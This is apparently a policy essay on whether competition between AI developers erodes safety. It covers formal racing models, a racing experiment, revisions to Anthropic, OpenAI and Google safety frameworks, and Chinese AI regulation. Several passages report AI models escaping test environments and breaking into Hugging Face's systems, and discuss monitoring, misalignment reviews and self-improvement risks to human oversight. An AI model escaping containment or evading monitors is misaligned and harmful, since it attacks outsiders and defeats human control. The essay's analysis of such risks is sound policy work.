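Gan calls the baseline illustrative. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put 50% of their compute into research. Because Gan assumes fast racing and works out which incentives could explain it, the model is not evidence that labs race that fast.

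If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%. The contest then explains less than half of the gap on average, and the hazard externality explains more.

Below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs past the assumed 50% share, so no strength of contest fits it. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan report medians below that threshold, at 5% to 10%, although they don't assume a takeoff at full speed. The fit also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because concentrating the danger into fewer months makes it more tempting to hurry through them. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, the labs race even harder, at 95%.

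The model's most important assumption is that safety knowledge builds up month by month even if labs devote few resources to it. This is why delay is so valuable in the model. If safety knowledge did not grow, a slowdown would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor coordinated ones would choose it. A pause would therefore bring less benefit than Gan calculates if safety researchers need the newest models to make progress.

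The three labs in the model also have no foreign rivals. A common rule for American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue, and the model does not cover that case.

### Does greater danger stop a race?

Companies that would be harmed by a catastrophe have a selfish reason to avoid one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when that reason is strong enough for companies to deliberately slow development (pacing) without government involvement. Their model has two firms, but they think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

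Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. When it is above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow from racing to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm slows while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − g)α, which is more because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. For a constant disaster rate λ above the safety level, these two amounts divide the possible outcomes:

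- **λ below (1 − g)(α − β):** Firms that start level with safety cannot sustain pacing, because racing pays better even when both do it.
- **λ between the two amounts:** Both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm would prefer mutual pacing, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race.
- **λ above (1 − g)α:** Racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Pacing is stable.

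With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances almost as fast as the firms can (g = 0.9), the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes firms more willing to wait for it, because they lose less by waiting.

However, a leader may prefer to keep racing even when the risk is high. If its capability is already far above the safety level, waiting for safety to catch up may take too long and be too dangerous, so restraint is easier to start early, while the gap is small.

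Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when competitors deploy, because they suffer it whoever causes it. Suppose that deploying an AI brings a prize of 100 with probability 80% and a loss of 1,000 to everyone with probability 20%. A company that deploys can expect 80 − 200 = −120. If it waits and its rival deploys the same technology, it can expect −200. It therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Doubling the loss to 2,000 takes another 200 from both options and changes nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

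The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a company holds back. In Tan's model, the rival goes ahead anyway and the danger stays the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader sets the level of danger, so it can lower the risk by waiting, and its rival may then wait too. Which model fits better depends on how close the competitors are and whether the follower would also stop. A leader several months ahead can remove several months of danger by pausing, but when two companies are level, a pause removes very little unless both take part.

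Tan is also pessimistic about "warning shots", accidents serious enough to frighten people but too small to end the race. Tan expects companies to keep racing after such an accident because the winner's prize is as large as before. Tan proposes making the company that causes a disaster liable for everyone's losses, or making the winner share the prize.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies that could agree to slow down may still fail to do so if they cannot observe each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which a firm can break a mutual slowdown without its rival noticing. If the lag lasts L, the firm builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the slowdown therefore survives only if the lag is short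 enough.

The longer American and Chinese developers keep their best models private, the harder it is for them to trust that their rivals are slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, inside companies, where they could follow internal progress before anything is released.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. In their model, a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by cutting its own precautions. In the newer model, a company that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the expectation of this response discourages cheating. Knowledge of rivals therefore helps when competitors already have some arrangement to protect, but without one it can lead them to cut precautions because they see how close the race is.

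*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If firms take too long to detect that a rival has stopped, neither wants to stop first, and in some outcomes both race until disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely that the other will never stop, every outcome ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection removes this temptation.

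Gan also considers a fuller form of openness, an ideal case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so there is no contest. Each lab's research also advances all the labs together. If there are three labs, extra research by one brings a third of the usual gain in time and a third of the usual increase in danger. Each lab therefore weighs the two exactly as the whole industry would, and the labs slow to the coordinated pace without any rule.

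In practice, developers are much less open than this. Chinese developers usually publish only after they have finished a model, and the leading American ones publish much less. Even a short delay gives the publisher a head start, which restores part of the contest. Gan also notes that findings published for American rivals would reach foreign ones.

### What happens when more companies join

More competitors generally make the race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the first AGI is more likely to cause a disaster.

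The three economists also find a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, Dziuda gave the same reason for racing as Tan. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate".

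Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they use some of the extra resources for precautions, but more dangerous when there are many. A government that limits computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. US chip controls are harder to assess because they restrict only the Chinese side and may affect the size of the lead as well as each company's resources.

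Gan's model gives a rough sense of scale. Two labs would put 11% of their compute into research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three would put in 50%, with a 75% chance, and four would reach the limit of 95%, with an 81% chance. These figures assume that an additional lab adds no danger simply by existing. If each lab does bring its own danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

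It is unclear how many companies to count as competitors in the formal models. China has dozens of developers with competitive AI systems, but a developer that cannot win the race gives the leaders little reason to hurry. The formal models imply that if several caught up, the danger would increase even if each were as careful as the current leaders.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company's credible commitment to be careful can leave every firm better off, because its competitors slow down too. Judging by Gan's 27% figure, the effect may be modest. The company must also be able to hold itself to its promise, and Anthropic has probably made its promises less convincing by weakening its safety pledges.

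### When customers pay for safety

All these models assume that safety slows a company down without helping it sell anything. That assumption is wrong for many everyday safety problems. A business that wants a chatbot for its customers will pay more for one that doesn't insult them or give them bad legal advice.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training. The agencies then negotiate their fees, decide whether to train the model further on their own data, and compete for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or fines. Safety training reduces those costs, with diminishing returns.

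Competition gives the agencies another reason to invest in safety, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Suppose two agencies sell fairly similar services and a safer chatbot cuts one agency's unit costs by a tenth. With plausible invented values in Tsoy's equations (costs of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), that agency's profit rises by 36% and its rival's falls by 13%, while their combined profit rises by only 12%. Each agency therefore has more reason to invest in safety than it would if the two maximised their joint profit.

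The AI provider may invest too little in safety training, because the training benefits every agency but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees. This weakens the case for relying on competition, because frontier developers are in the provider's position. In Tsoy's main model, competition between the agencies raises safety, which does not show that competition between Anthropic and Moonshot makes their AI safer. A legal minimum standard would increase safety investment in Tsoy's model, though a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

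Tsoy analyzes "lower-impact errors", such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains why the distinction matters. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in showing that markets need insurers, but bases the argument on a long economic literature about accidents.

The literature separates harm to customers from harm to outsiders. If an AI coding agent introduces a fault that shuts down a customer's business, the customer can demand compensation and change suppliers. If a model escapes during testing and attacks strangers' computers, the victims have no contract with the developer that they could end. The break-ins by Anthropic's models were of this second kind because they happened during security tests and involved no sale.

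The law can make a company pay for such harm, but it cannot take more than the company owns. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing. If one of its models caused $5 trillion of damage, most victims would get nothing, so the threat of lawsuits gives the company too little reason to prevent a disaster of that size. Tan's proposal to make companies liable for everyone's losses has the same weakness. Compulsory insurance could help by charging a company in advance for the risks it takes, if insurers could estimate them.

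Even when customers are the ones at risk, they may not reward safety, because they may be unable to tell which model is safer. Trout notes that companies then tend to take too little care. Competition can also reduce spending on safety research that companies must pay for in advance, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

Some safety work protects both customers and outsiders. A model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a business and less likely to act against people's wishes elsewhere. Other precautions protect outsiders but make the model less useful to some customers. A filter that blocks help with cyberattacks will sometimes block requests from a legitimate security researcher, who may then choose a competitor's model with weaker filters. Competition for such customers gives developers a reason to weaken the filters that keep outsiders safe.

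## Whether racing has lowered safety in practice

Competition has pushed the leading American AI developers to weaken their safety promises, and Anthropic openly gives it as a reason. It is less clear whether competition has also reduced the precautions they take. OpenAI reportedly shortened its testing in 2025, but in August 2026 it paused part of its training while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. Competition from other American companies seems to affect these decisions more directly than competition from Chinese ones.

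### What would count as evidence

Signs that racing has lowered safety would include developers spending less on it, testing models for less time, weakening their safety commitments or releasing models with known faults. None of these would be proof, because a developer might have done the same without a rival.

| Sign | Other possible causes | What would point to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gets a smaller share of staff or compute | The rest of the company grew faster | The share falls after a competitor gains ground |
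| Shorter testing | Automated tests do the same work faster | Testers ask for more time and managers cite a competitor's launch |
| Weaker commitments | The old rules were vague or impossible to meet | The company gives competition as its reason |
| Release despite known faults | Managers thought the faults minor, or wanted revenue | The company holds back similar models when no competitor is close |

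Every frontier AI developer has several close competitors, so researchers can't make the ideal comparison, between similar developers with and without a close competitor. The evidence comes instead from experiments, published rules and the timing of companies' decisions.

### A two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 online participants play companies, each racing one opponent to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. They could see each other's past choices and positions. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

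The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, with probability

setback risk = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, players give up points by being cautious. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum setback risk is 90%, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% risk, so that player can expect about 99 points. Participants in all three groups chose Unsafe frequently.

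The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants did not choose Safe significantly more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. After those predictions failed, the researchers ran an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, which produced the finding in the paper's title.

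The clearest pattern in that analysis was that participants imitated their opponents. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The effect of falling behind was weaker, and the evidence for it is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.3. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, where the usual limit is 0.05), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers excluded each participant's first choice. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate pointed the other way, with participants slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again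 if they were ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. With a 10% maximum risk, players did best by always choosing Unsafe. At 60%, they did best by starting with Unsafe and then copying the opponent, and at 90% by starting with Safe and then copying the opponent. The simulation matched the participants' behaviour best when it included a lot of random choice.

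A game with small stakes can show that people tend to match a rival's risk-taking even when they bear the danger themselves, but not how strongly a company would do so, because companies decide over months and have lawyers, regulators and employees who can resign. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment could not compare behaviour with and without competition. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas in the formal models much of the pressure to race comes from danger that falls on others.

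### Promises that depend on rivals

Weaker commitments are the best-documented sign that racing has lowered safety, because developers publish their safety frameworks. These frameworks set out the safeguards a more dangerous model needs before it is trained or released. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all changed theirs to take account of less careful competitors.

#### Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. In the current version (2026), the company blames a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But it adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it weakened its promise because of what rivals might do.

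An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with competitors. It said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Studies of whether its models could help make biological weapons took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Some of the planned security measures may also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. These problems would exist without a race, though a company under less pressure could have responded to inconclusive tests by waiting.

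Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a close competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is when racing is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

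Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* pointed out, although GovAI's first reaction to the revision was "rather negative". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Both points are fair. The revision removed a limit on Anthropic's future conduct, which will matter most when the next safeguards become expensive.

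#### OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

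These conditions make the clause hard to use secretly, but they allow OpenAI's safeguards to fall as other developers' do. If the least careful developer lowers its safeguards twice, OpenAI can lower its own twice and still be the more protective of the two. The only real limit is the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

Google's version has fewer conditions. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), releasing another model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. The passage does not require Google to announce when it relies on this argument. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the April 2026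 revision better overall but still dependent on Google's own judgement.

| Developer | What a careless rival changes | Main limit | Rivals given as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No promise to delay if the rival is close | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on rivals' risks | "Other frontier AI developers" |
| OpenAI | It may lower safeguards | It must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival | "Another frontier AI model developer" |
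| Google | It may accept more risk of misuse | Its own assessment of the remaining risk | Other "publicly available models" |

None of the three names China or an American company as the reason. But Chinese open-weight models fit the wording of Google's clause especially well, because users can remove their safeguards. Google could argue that a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 adds little danger now that GLM-5.3 is public. Chinese releases could therefore lead American companies to weaken their safeguards even if none of them feels commercially threatened.

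Competition has also led more developers to adopt safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had one. Laws have since made some of these practices mandatory. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to show how it meets California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. A company must obey the law even if its rivals are careless, but a law that requires developers to publish a framework does not necessarily make the framework strict.

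### Staff, compute and testing time

Developers disclose very little about the resources they devote to safety. One exception is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which estimates that the company's new system for monitoring models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power.

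The 20% is relative to the compute used for the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's compute. If that work used a quarter of the company's compute (an invented figure), monitoring would use the equivalent of 5% of the total. Still, a company that cared only about speed would not devote that much compute to monitoring. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools, so it had been training very capable models without watching all of them.

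Staff numbers are even harder to find. OpenAI says that it invests "aggressively" in alignment research, but gives no headcount. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's head of ethics, head of safety systems, former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its safety teams had all recently left by August. These departures do not show that the teams shrank, and people leave for many reasons. Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of safety work because AI models now do part of the safety research.

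The most direct evidence of racing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the process linked this to pressure to release quickly and stay competitive, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both could be true, but automation would not explain why testers felt they had too little time.

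Anthropic gave a different reason for changing the timing of its tests. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often rather than well. Six months is long enough for a competitor to release several models, but rushed tests every three months might reveal less than careful ones every six.

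Nobody can calculate the time between training and release from public information, because developers seldom announce when training ends. The dates of OpenAI's statements about its Astra model are a partial substitute. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and described the safeguards for its release. OpenAI therefore took 25 days to go from its first warning about the most dangerous model it had ever assessed to a release plan. That seems short, although the company had been working on safeguards before August.

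### What outsiders think of the results

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks independent experts to grade AI developers' safety practices. The table shows the July 2026 grades for the three highest-ranked companies in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
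| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall | C+ | C | C |

The reviewers rated the companies highest on sharing information and lowest on existential safety, which concerns extreme risks from future AI systems. They also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

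Companies further behind the frontier generally received lower grades, and DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral all failed. This fits the idea that developers take fewer precautions when they fall behind, but these companies may also have less money for safety, or their models may be less dangerous and need less protection. The grades assess documents and practices at one moment, so they can't show what a company would have done without rivals. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves.

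Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

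Given METR's judgement, the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence that racing is harmless. Limited capability protects people only until models become more capable, and every developer is working to make them so. If safeguards do not improve at least as fast as capabilities, the risk could rise even if no company cuts its safety budget.

### Slowdowns under competition

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 is the strongest evidence against the view that racing has lowered safety. In July some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped using models on its research computers wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools, then restored the work in stages. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that after the August warning about Astra, OpenAI slowed the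 model's development and told the White House that the release would be late.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Its main competitor, Anthropic, was not slowing down and had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares.

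OpenAI may have paused partly because its framework, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level. The company could have argued that Astra's abilities were still uncertain, but it acted before it had confirmed them. It also announced that it would rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked that decision to Astra's approach to the Critical level. Whether the new version keeps an equally firm rule will be better evidence about competitive pressure than the two-week pause is.

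Rivals also compete for researchers, which can favour caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. But he expected "market pressures" to influence how long such efforts last.

OpenAI held back another model in late September, and Anthropic later delayed a training run by at least six weeks. These decisions show that companies sometimes pause without waiting for their competitors to do the same. Competition could still make pauses shorter or postpone them until something has gone wrong. OpenAI introduced its strictest monitoring and isolation rules after its models had broken into another company.

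Outside assessors have also gained access to AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and it cannot veto their reports. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessors also publish independently. Both companies can still remove some confidential information from the reports. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, in which case competition raised the standard, but it could have started negotiating before Anthropic acted.

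### American rivals and Chinese ones

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek-R1's release, Sam Altman responded on X by calling DeepSeek an invigorating competitor and promising that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had already planned to do so around the end of January. Altman's post shows that OpenAI intended to move faster, but not that it skipped any tests.

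Google revised its safety framework on 4 February, two weeks after R1 appeared. Its announcement called the security of advanced models a "collective-action problem", meaning that one company's protections are worth much less if others do not adopt them (Google DeepMind, 2025). The revision also introduced a stricter process for preventing misuse of Google's most capable models. Google had probably begun the revision before R1 appeared, since two weeks is very little time to rewrite a company-wide policy.

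The first major change of pace at a leading American developer after Kimi K3's release in July 2026 came three weeks later, when OpenAI decided to slow Astra down. OpenAI attributed the decision to its own model's hacking ability and did not mention Moonshot. Kimi K3 may have created pressure internally, but evidently not enough to outweigh a serious security failure and a warning about the next model.

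About two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and postponed work on advertising and shopping tools to concentrate on ChatGPT, The Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days. The memo was about product quality, so it is evidence of haste more than of weaker safeguards. OpenAI is not known to have made a comparable reorganisation after Kimi K3.

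| Rival's release | What followed at American developers | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Altman promised earlier releases; Google revised its framework | Unclear; Google tightened its process against misuse |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | OpenAI moved staff to ChatGPT and released GPT-5.2 | More haste, with no direct evidence of skipped tests |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | OpenAI slowed Astra and paused some training | More precautions, for reasons unrelated to Kimi |

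Three cases are too few to measure the difference, and the Hugging Face break-in makes the last one especially hard to interpret. Still, it makes sense that American rivals matter more from day to day, because they compete for the same large customers, investors and researchers, and their models are the closest in ability. A Chinese company with a cheaper, slightly weaker model threatens an American developer's prices more than its place at the frontier.

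Competition with China seems to affect safety mainly through US government policy. When Anthropic explained why it had dropped its promise to pause, it complained that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that government action on safety was slow. It did not mention China there, but Trump has given America's lead over China as a reason not to cooperate much on safety. If fear of China prevents rules that would bind all American developers, any developer that slows down on its own risks losing ground to domestic rivals.

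The same fear can increase spending on security, which is one kind of safety. Companies that expect Chinese intelligence services to steal their models have a commercial reason to protect them better, which also makes it harder for criminals to obtain a dangerous model. Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft, and its framework commits it to ambitious research on protecting models from "the world's best-resourced attackers".

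## What China is aiming for, and how it handles safety

China's government has not published a plan to race to superintelligence. Its programmes aim to get AI used across the economy, although several Chinese developers say they want to build AGI and are raising money for it. The binding rules for these developers mostly concern political content, while protection against catastrophic misuse and loss of control depends on guidance and promises.

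### What the government wants

Chan told Congress in April that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI". They want AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes many industries more productive. The national AI plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" programme cover manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan's main targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It sets no target date for human-level AI.

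Beijing's actions mostly fit this account. To build a market for Chinese chips, it has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's, which slows China's best developers now. A government that expected a decisive race to end within two or three years would probably want every good chip it could get. It would also have reason to pool those chips in one project, but China's are spread across dozens of developers.

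State support for chipmaking would make sense with or without a race to superintelligence, because a country needs a lot of chips to serve AI to its whole economy. It is still often cited as evidence of a race. Chan himself calls it "Manhattan Project-like", and the latest Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Military interest in AI is also ambiguous evidence. China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, and AI far short of superintelligence is useful for drones, target recognition and hacking.

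A better objection is that China's modest goals may reflect its circumstances. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption partly to shortages of compute and capital. A government that can't win on scale has good reason to compete on something else, and could change course if it had more chips. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh puts more weight on choice, arguing that Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development. The published plans don't show how much of China's approach is choice and how much is necessity.

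### What the companies want

Chinese developers talk about AGI much more than the government does. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both named it as their goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim. Alibaba has a commercial reason to promote the idea, since it rents out the computers needed to build superintelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, was skeptical: "in reality, they're selling cloud services" (NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025)).

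In July 2026 Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told staff that the company would concentrate its resources on long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety. Two days earlier Z.ai had sold HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) of new shares and said it would spend the money by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山* (2026). The sale raised seven times as much as Z.ai's IPO, and about as much as the four largest American spenders planned to invest every two days in 2026.

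Recursive self-improvement, the third of Tang's areas, is the most contentious. An AI system helps to build a better system, which then does the same, so progress could speed up with less and less human involvement. Tang regards it as a critical path to AGI and has warned that it creates new risks for human oversight (Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*). In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", which sets out a five-stage route to recursive self-improvement (CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026)).

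jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but give much less thought to AI far beyond it. If so, they may underrate the dangers of what they are building, because a model that can train its successor may not stop at the human level for long. Some Chinese scientists do worry about this. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in an interview with a People's Daily commentator, and asked what would happen if a superintelligence turned out to be malevolent (China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026)).

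Some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI with far less money than their American rivals, and the Chinese government has other priorities. A secret state programme is possible, but it would compete with them for the same scarce chips.

### The binding rules are mostly about content

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow interim measures that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other agencies. The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, so in practice a chatbot needs official clearance before its public launch.

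A national standards committee set out the tests in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). The document lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services. A developer should have people check at least 4,000 samples of its training data and find at least 96% acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

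At least 500 other questions test whether the model is too cautious, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. They include questions about China's political system and history, so to pass, a developer has to teach the model acceptable answers rather than make it avoid politics altogether.

Developers must measure how often their chatbots mishandle political questions, but no comparable requirement exists for catastrophic risks, such as a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen. The 2024 document advises developers to watch for long-term dangers, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, but sets no pass mark for them.

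China's regulator can already use the registration system to block a chatbot over its political content, and could use it to screen for biological risks by adding questions to the test. American regulators have no general power of this kind. But the interim measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, including those used only for research or internally. A model that trains its successor inside a laboratory could therefore become dangerous long before anyone tried to register it.

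Officials also seem more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue AI, as Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The state-led safety benchmark that China began building in July addresses data leaks and made-up answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

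The courts add a weaker form of pressure. Under a recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court, someone harmed by AI software must show both that the harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers are expected to take more care as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots (Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). Because the software rule requires fault, a developer that followed normal industry practice could escape liability for a disaster, especially if that practice was poor across the industry.

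### Guidance on extreme risks

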